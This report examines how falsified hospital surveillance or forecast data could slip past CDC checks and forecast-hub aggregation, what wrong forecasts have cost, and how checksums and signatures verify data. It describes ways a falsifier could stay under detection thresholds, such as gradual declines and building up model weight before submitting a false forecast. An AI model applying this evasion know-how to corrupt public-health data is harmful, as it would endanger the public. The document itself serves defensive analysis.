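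Health agencies first check surveillance data automatically. The CDC can take a few hours to return errors and warnings, according to Juvare's *Check the Status of Hospital Respiratory Data*, a help page for hospitals that use the company's reporting software. In general, a format check catches missing fields and text where a number belongs. Range checks reject impossible values, as they do for weather readings, but for hospital data they also have to allow for codes. A hospital without an intensive care unit enters 9999 for its intensive care beds, meaning "not applicable", and a program that treated the code as a number would record 9,999 beds. Neither check would catch a plausible false number.

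Comparing a hospital's figures with one another can reveal subtler mistakes. The CDC warns hospitals not to report everyone in a bed as a new admission. Suppose a hospital admits four flu patients a day and each stays five days, so that 20 are in its beds each day. If it reports 20 new admissions every day, its weekly total will be 140 instead of 28. Hospitals also have to report how many patients were in their beds on Wednesday. In this example, that number would equal the new admissions reported for Wednesday, which should rarely happen. This check would not catch someone who took the correct figures for admissions and occupied beds and halved both.

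The CDC also evaluates trends, reporting delays and consistency between data sources. Suppose a hospital normally admits 25 flu patients a week. If the number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about √25, or 5, so a test for sudden changes with limits of three standard deviations would flag any count below 10 or above 40. The test would catch a zero or a 25 mistyped as 250. But if the hospital hid enough patients to lower its reported count by 10% each week, the count would take nine weeks to fall below 10. In a real flu season, admissions can double within a couple of weeks, so the limits have to be wider during the season, when a false count would matter most.

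The CDC leaves invalid values out of its calculations and works with hospitals to correct errors, according to its *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2025). To keep out partial reports, it counts new admissions only from hospitals that reported for the whole week, so a hospital that misses one day is left out of that week's count. For a different kind of NHSN data, on infections that patients catch in hospital, staff contact hospitals about suspected as well as confirmed errors, according to the CDC's *Data Quality*. These queries should catch most honest mistakes, because someone at the hospital rechecks the original records, but they would fail if the person answering had falsified the report.

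The CDC also has very little time to query the data before the forecasts are due. It releases preliminary counts on Wednesday, within a day of the hospitals' deadline, and final ones on Friday. Teams must submit their forecasts by 11 p.m. on Wednesday, so they work from the preliminary counts, which the CDC has had the least time to check.

### Correcting for late reports

Forecasters can make a nowcast by correcting the latest count based on how much earlier counts grew as reports came in. In this invented example, all reports arrive within two weeks.

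| Week of admission | First count | Count one week later | Count two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 800 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Week 2 | 880 | 1,045 | 1,100 |
| Week 3 | 960 | 1,140 | not yet known |
| Week 4 | 1,040 | not yet known | not yet known |

For weeks 1 to 3, the first counts add up to 2,640 and the counts a week later to 3,135, 1.1875 times as many. For weeks 1 and 2, the total then grew from 1,995 to 2,100, by a factor of about 1.053. Multiplying the first count for week 4 by both factors gives an estimate of 1,300 admissions, 25% more than hospitals have reported so far.

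This correction enlarges false reports along with real ones. If someone added 100 invented admissions to the first count for week 4, the estimate would rise by 125. A first count that later doubles or shrinks suggests a change in reporting, so the table can also serve as a check, but only after the forecast has been made.

The COVID-19 hub lets teams submit an estimate for the week that has just ended along with their forecasts. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025), by two members of Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists incomplete first counts, delays and errors among the main difficulties. Delphi also had only about two seasons of usable hospital data to train on, because the pandemic had made the earlier ones abnormal. One season of bad reports would have spoiled about half of that data.

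### Comparing different signs of an epidemic

Someone who falsified hospital admissions would leave other traces of the epidemic unchanged. The CDC recommends reading admissions alongside emergency department visits, test results and wastewater measurements. Emergency visits tend to change one to two weeks before admissions, according to the CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026). Each comparison helps with a different problem:

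- The share of tests that are positive helps to detect a drop in testing. If laboratories do half as many tests, confirmed cases may fall by half while that share stays about the same.
- Emergency visits can reveal missing admissions, but both figures may come from the same hospital's computers, so one break-in could distort both.
- False hospital reports do not affect wastewater samples.
- Deaths can confirm or contradict a reported fall in severe illness, but too late for a forecast of the next three weeks.

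Such comparisons detect a lasting distortion better than a brief one. Suppose the ratio of admissions to virus in wastewater normally varies by about 15% from week to week, and hospitals start to leave a further tenth of their admissions out of their reports every week. After one week the ratio is 10% too low, well within the usual variation. After four weeks it is 34% too low, or about 2.8 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, and an agency would have good reason to investigate. The cause might still be innocent, such as a milder variant.

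The CDC's ratings of hospital admissions, from "very low" to "very high", are partly protected in this way. For influenza and RSV, the agency compares current NHSN data with thresholds it sets using separate surveillance networks. False NHSN reports could put a state in the wrong category but could not move the thresholds. For COVID-19, both the thresholds and the current figures come from NHSN.

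### How forecasts enter a hub

FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, began in 2013. In one week of February 2026, 29 groups contributed 37 forecasts, according to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). Most were at universities, but Google, Los Alamos National Laboratory, California's health department and a CDC team also took part. In the 2025–26 season, the teams forecast both new hospital admissions and the share of emergency visits due to influenza, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*.

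The COVID-19 hub works much the same way. Teams submit their forecasts as files through GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* explains that a person must review every new model and every change to a model's description. The hub then automatically accepts a model's weekly forecasts if they pass the software's checks and come from someone on the list of approved submitters. That list is part of the model's description, so an outsider can't add a name to it unless a reviewer accepts the change.

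Someone who stole an approved submitter's password could still send a false forecast, which can pass checks that the file has the right format and that its numbers are in a possible order. The older European COVID-19 hub's instructions for maintainers, *weekly merges* (2022), also told them to look at a plot of each submission and make sure the forecasts did not look "completely off". That would stop an absurd forecast, though probably not one that was 20% too high.

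### What the median protects against

Each team submits quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. The 50% quantile is the middle of the forecast, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles enclose a 95% prediction interval. For every quantile, FluSight takes the median of the values from all the models.

Suppose five models forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 1,000 admissions, and somebody has tampered with the last one. The mean is 281, but the median is 105. With the other four forecasts fixed, the fifth can only move the median between 100 and 105, however extreme it is. Two false forecasts could not push the median beyond the range of the three genuine ones, but an attacker who controlled three forecasts could choose the median.

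Protection therefore depends on the number of forecasts. With 37, an attacker would need to control 19 to choose the median freely, though fewer could still shift it a little. One laboratory at Northeastern University contributed to four of the 37 flu forecasts in February 2026. If all four were far too high, the median would move up by two places among the other 33. In April 2026, the COVID-19 hub had only three forecasts of emergency visits, from three groups. An attacker who controlled two of them could choose the median freely, and one who controlled a single forecast could move it anywhere between the other two. Forecasts of COVID-19 admissions were safer because there were 12, from 11 groups.

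*Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* compares the median with two other ways that hubs can combine forecasts, the mean and the linear pool. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. The false forecast of 1,000 would therefore hardly change the middle of the combined forecast, but it would leave a 20% chance of about 1,000 admissions, which a hospital preparing for a bad week might act on.

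### Scores and weights

FluSight scores forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(u_k-l_k) + d_k\Big]\right)$$

Here y is the reported outcome, m is the median of the forecast, and K is the number of prediction intervals. Interval k runs from l_k to u_k and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α_k. The distance from the outcome to the interval is d_k, which is zero if the outcome falls inside. The score penalises wide intervals as well as those that miss the outcome. A forecast with a median of 1,200 and a single 95% interval from 900 to 1,500 scores 10 if hospitals report 1,200 admissions and 210 if they report 1,600.

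A hub could give more weight to models with better past scores. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested this on three flu seasons. They based the weights on each model's scores over the previous two, four or six weeks and capped each model's weight at 30% of the total. They then compared weighted medians and weighted means with FluSight's ordinary median. The table gives the national scores. The baseline carries the previous week's count forward with some added noise.

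| Season | FluSight's unweighted median | Weighted medians | Weighted means | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 2,502 to 2,851 | 6,018 to 9,301 | 3,716 |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 1,650 to 2,005 | 1,762 to 1,896 | 2,454 |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 2,577 to 3,065 | 2,272 to 2,772 | 5,025 |

In 2022–23 every weighted mean did worse than the baseline. Their scores were also higher than their average errors, which is unusual, so a few extremely wide or misplaced intervals probably caused much of the poor performance. As far as is known, nobody had tampered with these forecasts, but a false forecast would affect a mean in the same way. The median protects against such forecasts, but in 2024–25 the best weighted mean scored 20% better. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the unweighted median until another method consistently does better.

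Weights would also give an attacker a reason to submit good forecasts at first. After six weeks of them, the attacker's model could have the maximum weight of 30%, and the attacker could then submit a false forecast. In the example with five models, if the other four shared the remaining weight equally, the weighted mean would rise to about 371, but the weighted median would stay at 105.

### How accurate the combined forecasts have been

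The combined forecasts have usually done well. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons up to 2024–25 and found that the ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year. The COVID-19 ensemble had the best (lowest) score in 2024–25, at 35.2 against 37.8 for the next best, according to Delphi. However, most teams' 95% intervals were too narrow.

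The CDC does not appear to have published scores for the hubs for 2025–26 yet, so there is less evidence for that season. In February 2026 it reported that the flu forecasts had again become less accurate when admissions changed rapidly. The ensemble forecast from the same week predicted 4,100 to 24,000 admissions for the week ending 28 February. If the true number were 10,000 and false reports reduced the reported count to 7,000, that count would still fall well inside the interval, so comparing forecasts with later reports is a weak test for tampering. The CDC's *Flu Forecasting* (2026) shows that FluSight has continued into the 2026–27 season.

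### When every model uses the same false data

Taking the median of several forecasts limits the effect of one bad model, but not of bad data that all the models share. Suppose five sound models would forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 115 admissions from complete reports. If a fifth of admissions are missing from the reports and every forecast falls in proportion, the forecasts become 72, 80, 84, 88 and 92. The median falls from 105 to 84, but the forecasts are as close together as before, so nothing about them suggests a problem.

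Even without tampering, the models tend to be wrong together. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds that their errors are highly correlated, which limits the benefit of combining them. If n forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their mean has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

This would be 0.16σ with 37 independent forecasts, but it is 0.78σ with a correlation of 0.6, and adding more forecasts of the same kind could never bring it below 0.77σ. Adding models that use wastewater or other separate data should help more than adding models that use only NHSN counts.

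The hubs ask teams to forecast the number of admissions that hospitals will report. If hospitals began to leave out a fifth of their admissions, a team that noticed this in wastewater data and forecast the true number would score worse than one that followed the false reports. A hub that weighted models by their scores would then give less weight to the team that was right.

### Gaps in hospital reporting

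Hospitals did not have to report these data from May to October 2024, after the earlier requirement expired and before the current one began on 1 November. The CDC omits most of this period from the historical data it shows with its forecasts, so teams have a gap of about six months in the record.

First counts are still incomplete despite the requirement. In the latest week covered by the CDC's flu forecasts of 11 February 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data nationally and in 28 of the hub's 52 states and territories (counting Washington, DC). In the COVID-19 forecasts of April 2026, the same was true of 33 states and territories. Some of the missing reports will have arrived later, but too late for the forecasters to use. The CDC warns that low reporting could affect the forecasts. Low reporting also makes tampering harder to notice, because a few more missing reports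 hardly stand out when a fifth of hospitals have not sent complete data.

Emergency departments send their data to the CDC voluntarily, many of them automatically, and the CDC considers the number of visits reasonably stable over time. In February 2026, the CDC added emergency visits to its published COVID-19 forecasts. This gives forecasters a second signal to compare with hospital admissions, although the forecasts of emergency visits come from only three models.

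FluSight also accepted no forecasts in the week of 25 January 2025. Frutos and colleagues mention this without giving a reason. The new US administration had temporarily frozen most outside communication by federal health agencies that week. Two months later, the health department announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC. There seem to be no published figures on whether the cuts left fewer people to review hospital data or question hospitals about it, and the CDC does not attribute the low reporting rates to the cuts.

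### Checks for deliberate falsification

The CDC's public descriptions of its data checks cover errors, invalid values and missing reports, but include no test for deliberately falsified figures. It is unclear whether the ECDC, the UK Health Security Agency or the World Health Organization has published such a test.

The measures closest to a defense against data poisoning control who may submit data. The COVID-19 hub restricts each model's files to approved submitters, expressly to ensure that changes come from people who work on the model. The State of Oregon's *HAI Internal Validation Guidance*, which is about infections caught in hospital, advises hospitals to give NHSN users only the rights their jobs require and to close the accounts of people who no longer need them. These rules make it harder for an outsider to send false data, but they do not stop an approved user from doing so.

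The ordinary checks would also catch careless fraud, because they flag figures that look wrong, whatever the cause. An agency may also have tests for fraud that it keeps secret, because anyone who knew their limits could choose false figures within them.

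## What wrong forecasts cost

False data that get past an agency's checks do harm only if they change what somebody does. No known attack on a forecast has caused harm that anyone could measure, so the best evidence comes from honest mistakes. These are an imperfect guide to attacks because ordinary forecast errors are mostly small and fall on random days, while an attacker could choose the day and place where a wrong forecast would do the most damage.

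### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town can pay a cost C for protection, such as a temporary flood barrier, which would prevent a loss L if a flood came. If the probability of a flood is p, going without the barrier costs pL on average. The town should therefore put up the barrier when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the town should act whenever the probability is above 10%. If the true probability is 30% but a corrupted forecast gives 5%, the town does nothing, and its expected cost is 30 instead of 10. If the true probability is 2% but the forecast puts it at 30%, the town pays 10 for protection when doing nothing would have cost 2 on average.

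Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L from an event with probability p. A forecast that wrongly discourages protection adds pL − C to the expected cost, which reaches L − C if the event was certain. A forecast that wrongly encourages protection adds C − pL, which reaches C if the event was impossible. The worst missed event is therefore more expensive than the worst false alarm when protection costs less than half the loss. For example, moving patients out of a hospital that turns out to be safe usually does far less harm than leaving them in one that floods.

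The order reverses when protection is expensive. The table also includes a case where protection costs 60, as it might if a city had to close its port for several days.

| Cost of protection | True probability | False forecast | Expected cost with a correct forecast | Expected cost with the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 5% | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 2% | 30% | 2 | 10 |
| 60 | 70% | 20% | 60 | 70 |
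| 60 | 10% | 80% | 10 | 60 |

False alarms can also add up, because an attacker could invent a storm on any quiet day but can hide one only when it is coming. In the first two rows, hiding one flood adds 20 to the expected cost and a false alarm adds 8, so three false alarms would cost more than one hidden flood.

A false forecast of 12% instead of 30% would not harm this town, which would still act. But other users of the same forecast have other thresholds. Suppose many users each stand to lose L, and their ratios C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast says q when the truth is p, only users whose ratio lies between q and p decide wrongly, and the average extra cost per user is

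$$\frac{L\,(p-q)^2}{2}$$

With L = 100, a forecast of 5% instead of 30% costs each user 3.1 on average. A forecast of 17.5%, which is half as far off, costs 0.8, a quarter as much. Small errors in a public forecast should therefore cost little and large ones disproportionately more. The simulated attacks that moved a hurricane in the forecast or erased a heatwave from it would cause large errors.

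### Temperature forecasts and deaths

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matches every recorded death in the contiguous United States between April 2005 and July 2017 to the National Weather Service's temperature forecast from the day before. It compares days in the same county that had similar temperatures but different forecasts. This method assumes that forecast errors are effectively random after accounting for location, season and actual weather, which seems reasonable because forecasters already use everything they know to avoid errors.

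On days when the forecast average over day and night was above 30 °C, each degree by which the forecast was too cold added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people over six days (standard error 0.029). That is about 3% of the average daily death rate of 2.245 per 100,000. Forecasts that were too hot had no clear effect. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and forecasts that were too warm increased deaths.

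People evidently change their plans when they expect heat. On hot days, a forecast one degree hotter, with the same actual temperature, was associated with 40 minutes less leisure time, more time spent on work and household tasks, and slightly higher electricity use at home. So a forecast that is too hot also has a downside, though it does not show up in the death records.

If an attacker made the forecast 3 °C too cold for a city of five million people, the estimate would imply about 11 extra deaths from one hot day (95% interval roughly 2 to 19). This extrapolates from mostly smaller errors, since their standard deviation in the study was only a little over 1 °C. The estimate also applies to days that forecasters expected to be very hot. If the false forecast fell below 30 °C, the study's smaller figure for warm days would apply, and the same calculation would give about two deaths.

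Shrader and colleagues also estimate that halving the spread of forecast errors would save 2,243 lives a year (95% interval about 1,000 to 3,500). Only 46 of those lives would be saved on the hottest days, and that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An individual error is most dangerous on a very hot day, but the average American had only six such days a year, compared with 188 days between 15 and 30 °C. An attacker who wanted to cause a single disaster would target extreme days, but a slight bias that lasted all year could do more harm in total.

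The hottest days will matter more as the climate warms. A follow-up study, *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, combines the effect of past errors with forecasters' expectations of future accuracy. If those expectations are right, better forecasts could reduce yearly heat deaths in the United States by 18% by 2100, according to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026). Faster improvement could increase the reduction to about 25%. Losing accuracy would therefore cause more deaths in a hotter climate than it does now.

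### Hurricanes and floods

The largest measured cost of wrong hurricane forecasts is property damage. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. They compared counties in the same state and the same storm, controlling for each county's actual wind and rain, to see whether those with worse forecasts suffered more.

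Damage was about $220 million higher per county where the forecast wind speed was 8 to 10 metres per second too low than where it was nearly right. That is about 15% of such a county's yearly economic output. An error of 4 to 6 metres per second added $47 million, so doubling the error more than quadrupled the added damage, which is roughly consistent with the formula for many users. Errors of 8 to 10 metres per second made up only 1.7% of the observations.

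Forecasts also affect where public money goes. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second received $36 million more in federal funds for emergency protection than counties where forecasters expected almost no wind. About 18% of this protective spending went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres per second, and some of it was probably unnecessary in hindsight. A false forecast could leave one county unprepared and send its share of the money to another, although governors have to request the aid and the president has to approve it.

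Molina and Rudik calculate that the faster improvement in wind forecasts since 2007 has lowered the total cost of hurricanes, including spending on protection as well as damage, by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. Their estimate was 19% and $5 billion per hurricane in December 2023, and 23% and $2 billion in another version of the paper. The central estimate behind the latest figure is that each unit of squared error in the wind forecast costs a county with hurricane-force winds $5.5 million, with a standard error of $1.7 million. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion for the saving per storm.

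Forecasts that overestimated the wind slightly reduced damage, presumably because people prepared more thoroughly. Molina and Rudik warn against concluding that agencies should exaggerate, because their damage data omit much of what households and businesses spend on preparation.

Pappenberger and colleagues estimated in 2015 that river flood warnings from the European Flood Awareness System, which covers the whole continent, bring a benefit of around €400 for every euro invested. They combined the system's forecasts with figures for past flood damage and assumptions about how much of it people can prevent after a warning. The estimate is of potential savings, not measured differences in damage with and without warnings, and it depends on people acting on the warnings. In July 2021 floods killed more than 180 people in Germany even though the European system had sent notices to the authorities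 days earlier. An attack that suppressed those notices would have done less damage than the €400 figure suggests, because much of their value was already lost between the forecasters and the residents.

### The English spreadsheet error

When Public Health England lost nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests in 2020, the published counts left out most of a week's growth. Patients still got their results on time, but the results did not reach the contact tracers who were supposed to phone infected people and tell their contacts to stay at home. Two groups of researchers have used the error to measure the harm caused by the delay in tracing, and their estimates differ widely.

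Fetzer and Graeber's working paper *Does Contact Tracing Work?* compared parts of England that happened to have many missing cases with parts that had few. Infections and deaths then rose more where more cases were missing. The paper estimated a total of more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths. Their later paper, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), described the episode as close to a randomised trial because the failure was accidental.

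*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed individuals instead of comparing areas. It matched 15,285 of the delayed cases to contact-tracing records and compared them with 43,742 other people who tested positive at community sites at about the same time. Tracing took six days from the test in the delayed group and three days in the comparison group. The researchers expected the effect to appear mainly two steps down the chain, among people who met a contact not yet told to isolate. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

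| Outcome | Delayed cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Infections among the first patients' contacts outside the household | 6.3% (5.8 to 6.8) | 5.7% (5.5 to 5.9) |
| Infections one step further on, outside the household | 7.9% (6.5 to 9.2) | 5.9% (5.3 to 6.6) |
| Hospital admissions one step further on | 3.4% (3.0 to 3.9) | 3.2% (3.0 to 3.5) |
| Deaths per 10,000 people one step further on | 0 (0 to 6.1) | 1.4 (0.3 to 4.1) |

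There was some extra spread outside the home, but the groups did not differ in infections overall, and the researchers could not detect a difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Deaths were so rare among these contacts that the study could have missed a considerable increase.

The working paper's total is about eight additional infections for every missing case. Two more infections per hundred contacts could hardly account for that alone. The rest would have to come from contacts whom nobody reported, from later rounds of infection, or from differences between areas that were unrelated to the error. The study of individuals would not capture the first two, and in the comparison of areas the third could look like an effect of the delay. Several of the researchers who followed individuals worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over from the agency that made the mistake.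 Even so, the result of their direct comparison of patients is harder to explain by other causes, and the largest estimates deserve caution.

A wider review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, reached a similar conclusion about contact tracing as a whole, rating the evidence inconclusive. Researchers consistently reported a modest benefit in the 12 modelling studies it covered, but the one high-quality natural experiment, on a failure of the tracing system, did not point to one.

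These figures all describe damage from the delay in tracing, not from a bad forecast, and the delay would have happened even if nobody had used the counts to forecast anything. How much the false counts themselves delayed restrictions or hospital preparations is unknown. The error still shows that one corrupted file can affect several services at once, and that researchers' estimates of the damage may differ by more than a factor of ten even with complete records and two national studies.

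### Swine flu in 1976 and Ebola in 2014

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Federal health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. The flu never spread beyond the base. In December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later studies put the risk at roughly one additional case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 cases.

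The outcome alone does not prove the decision wrong. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. Even if the chance of that pandemic was only 2%, the campaign would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at $135,000 each, before counting its side effects. The cost-loss rule would favour vaccinating on those numbers. Officials could have made a better choice by producing the vaccine and storing it until a second outbreak appeared, as the virologist Albert Sabin came to recommend. In their 1978 review for the government, Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding to make and use the vaccine in a single step, and for not settling in advance what would make them reconsider.

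A stockpile also protects against falsified data. If an agency takes the cheap, reversible step first and waits for independent evidence before the expensive one, a false alarm costs it much less. But waiting is risky if the alarm is real, because immunity takes about two weeks to develop after an injection and a pandemic can cross a country in that time.

The best-known forecast of the 2014 Ebola epidemic was also far above the actual number of cases. In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

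The condition behind the projection did not hold, because governments sent money and staff, and people in the affected countries changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The same CDC report projected that the epidemic could be almost over by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Nobody can tell from the final count how much of the gap came from the response and how much from an overly pessimistic model. Some of the help arrived too late or in the wrong place. *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that nine of the 11 treatment centres built by the American military in Liberia had never had an Ebola patient.

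Long projections of this kind are particularly sensitive to false data on growth. At the time of the report, cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Cases that double every 20 days grow 64-fold in 120 days, while cases that double every 24 days grow only 32-fold. An attacker who made the epidemic appear to grow slightly faster could therefore double a four-month projection. The CDC's correction for unreported cases would have multiplied any invented cases by 2.5, much as a nowcast would.

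Both episodes also show that an attack would be difficult to recognise by its results, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards.

### Climate errors that last for decades

Errors in climate data affect decisions that people make only once in a generation. Engineers use rainfall records to draw flood maps and to size drains, bridges and dams. Building standards set how much wind and snow a roof must withstand, and insurers use past losses and climate models to set premiums.

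Suppose a map puts a house's chance of flooding at 1% a year when it is really 2%. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, instead of 26%. If a flood would do $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $4,000 a year instead of $2,000. An insurer who discovers the mistake can correct the premium at the next renewal, but the house will still be in the riskier location.

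The cost of an error depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed. Ignoring interest and inflation, suppose a flood barrier costs $3 million, lasts 50 years and prevents $10 million of damage in each flood. If the true risk of a flood is 1% a year, the barrier prevents $5 million of damage on average and is worth building. If someone had falsified the river records so that the risk appeared to be 0.5%, the expected benefit would appear to be only $2.5 million, and the town would not build the barrier. The town would then face $5 million of expected damage over the 50 years, $2 million more than the price of the barrier. If it discovered the error after five years and built the barrier then, its expected cost over the same 50 years would be $3.5 million. Early correction would therefore save $1.5 million of the $2 million extra cost.

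People defending climate data have time that a weather service does not. Several institutions can examine the same record over many years, and American law requires the government to review its flood maps every five years. But if a town approves 100 new houses a year on land that a map wrongly shows as safe, after five years 500 houses will be in danger, even once the map is corrected.

The Colorado River shows how long the effects of a mistake can last. When seven American states agreed to divide its water in 1922, they relied on flow records from an unusually wet period. Together with Mexico's share, which a treaty added in 1944, the agreements allocate 16.5 million acre-feet (about 20 cubic kilometres) a year. Since 2000 the river has supplied only 12 to 13 million, partly because the climate has warmed. The agreements are still hard to change because cities and farms grew up around the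 allocated amounts. The original measurements were genuine but too few, and someone who falsified a short record to overstate the flow could have caused the same trouble.

Designers normally give a dam or bridge a safety margin, which would absorb a small bias in the data whatever its cause. But the margin is meant for natural variation and faulty materials, and an undetected error leaves less of it for them.

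### False alarms and later warnings

A false alarm could also do harm by leading people to ignore the next warning. Studies disagree about this "cry wolf" effect, which seems to depend on the hazard and on how often the alarms are false.

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornadoes. In the United States, about three out of four tornado warnings have been false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that where the share of recent warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, there were 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. This comparison can't rule out other differences between places, and it doesn't record what individuals did. Survey results are mixed. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but Lim and colleagues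 (2019), who surveyed the south-eastern states, found no significant effect of the actual false-alarm rate.

The effect looks weaker for hurricanes. In 1996 many residents of the Carolina coast received evacuation orders for Hurricane Bertha and, eight weeks later, for Hurricane Fran. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the first evacuation, which proved unnecessary for many residents, had little influence on who left the second time. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger for themselves, whereas a tornado warning gives them only minutes.

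LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a laboratory version of the cost-loss problem to test how false alarms affect people's response to advice. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. More false alarms made them moderately less willing to follow the advice. They made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost. An agency that states probabilities might therefore lose less trust from a false alarm than one that only advises people to act, since a 30% chance of a flood means that usually no flood will come.

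People may trust forecasts less if they are consistently off by even a degree or two, according to a warning quoted in the Press Herald. In the Columbia SIPA interview, Stephan Thies, one of the researchers behind the heat study, says that as forecasts become more accurate, people who rely on them because they are always right could be worse off on the one day they are wrong. He adds that nobody yet knows how large this effect would be.

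### Suspicion without a false forecast

An attacker might not have to change a forecast at all. If people merely suspect that someone has tampered with it, they may ignore a correct warning. Take the town that should act above 10%, and suppose it receives an accurate forecast of 30%. Its officials believe there is a probability s that the forecast is fake, in which case the risk is only the usual 2%. They then estimate the risk as

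$$(1-s)\times 30\% + s\times 2\%$$

This falls below 10% when s is more than about 71%. The town then stays unprotected, and its expected cost is 30 instead of 10, the same as if an attacker had replaced the forecast with one of 5%. A warning nearer the threshold is easier to undermine. If the accurate forecast were 15%, a suspicion of 39% would be enough.

No study appears to have measured how people respond to forecasts after a suspected attack on a weather service or health agency. The nearest example is from climate science, where in November 2009 someone published emails stolen from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Critics claimed the emails proved that scientists had manipulated temperature data. Several inquiries found no fraud, although they criticised the unit for a lack of openness. Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) compared American surveys from 2008 and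 2010 and concluded that the affair had reduced trust in climate scientists, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Most Americans still trusted scientists more than other sources of information about climate. The surveys covered beliefs rather than actions, and people who doubt a temperature record may still evacuate before a hurricane.

An agency that finds signs of tampering must make a difficult decision about when to tell the public. Announcing a suspicion early may make people doubt sound forecasts, but keeping quiet may do more damage if the tampering becomes public some other way. The agency is in a better position if it can identify the affected data and show that the rest were not affected.

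## Tracing data to its source and showing it is unaltered

After a suspected attack, checksums, digital signatures and provenance records provide evidence of whether data have changed since they were recorded and who has handled them. Plausibility checks alone cannot show which data are sound, because a false value may look normal.

### One reading from thermometer to archive

Suppose a thermometer at an airport measures 18.4 °C. A computer at the station puts the value into a report and sends it to the national weather service, which converts the report to an international format and publishes it. Forecasting centres such as ECMWF download it for that day's analysis, and years later they may use it again in a reanalysis.

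A checksum is a short value that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver calculates again. A very simple one adds up the digits, so a reading of 18.4 gives 1 + 8 + 4 = 13. If a fault on the line turns the reading into 13.4, the receiver gets 8 and can tell that it changed. But 81.4 also gives 13, so real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-512, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result.

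A checksum does not show who calculated it. Someone who can replace both the reading and its checksum can send 21.9 with a matching checksum of 12, and the receiver will find nothing wrong.

A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The station keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the keys are numbers. Take a toy version in which the public key consists of 33 and 3 and the private key is 7. To sign the reading, the station raises its checksum to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

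$$13^7 \bmod 33 = 7$$

The signature is 7. The receiver raises it to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

$$7^3 \bmod 33 = 13$$

This matches the checksum of 18.4, so the signature came from someone with the private key. It does not match 12, the checksum of 21.9. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with today's computers.

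The station also has to sign the time and its own name. Otherwise someone could resend yesterday's signed 18.4 °C as today's reading.

A provenance record describes where data came from and what people did to them. For a temperature reading, it might include the type of thermometer, its last calibration, the site, the software and any later correction. People type in much of this information. Signing the record makes later changes detectable, but it does not show that the original entries were correct.

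| What happens to the reading of 18.4 °C | Checksum sent with it | Signature made at the station | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
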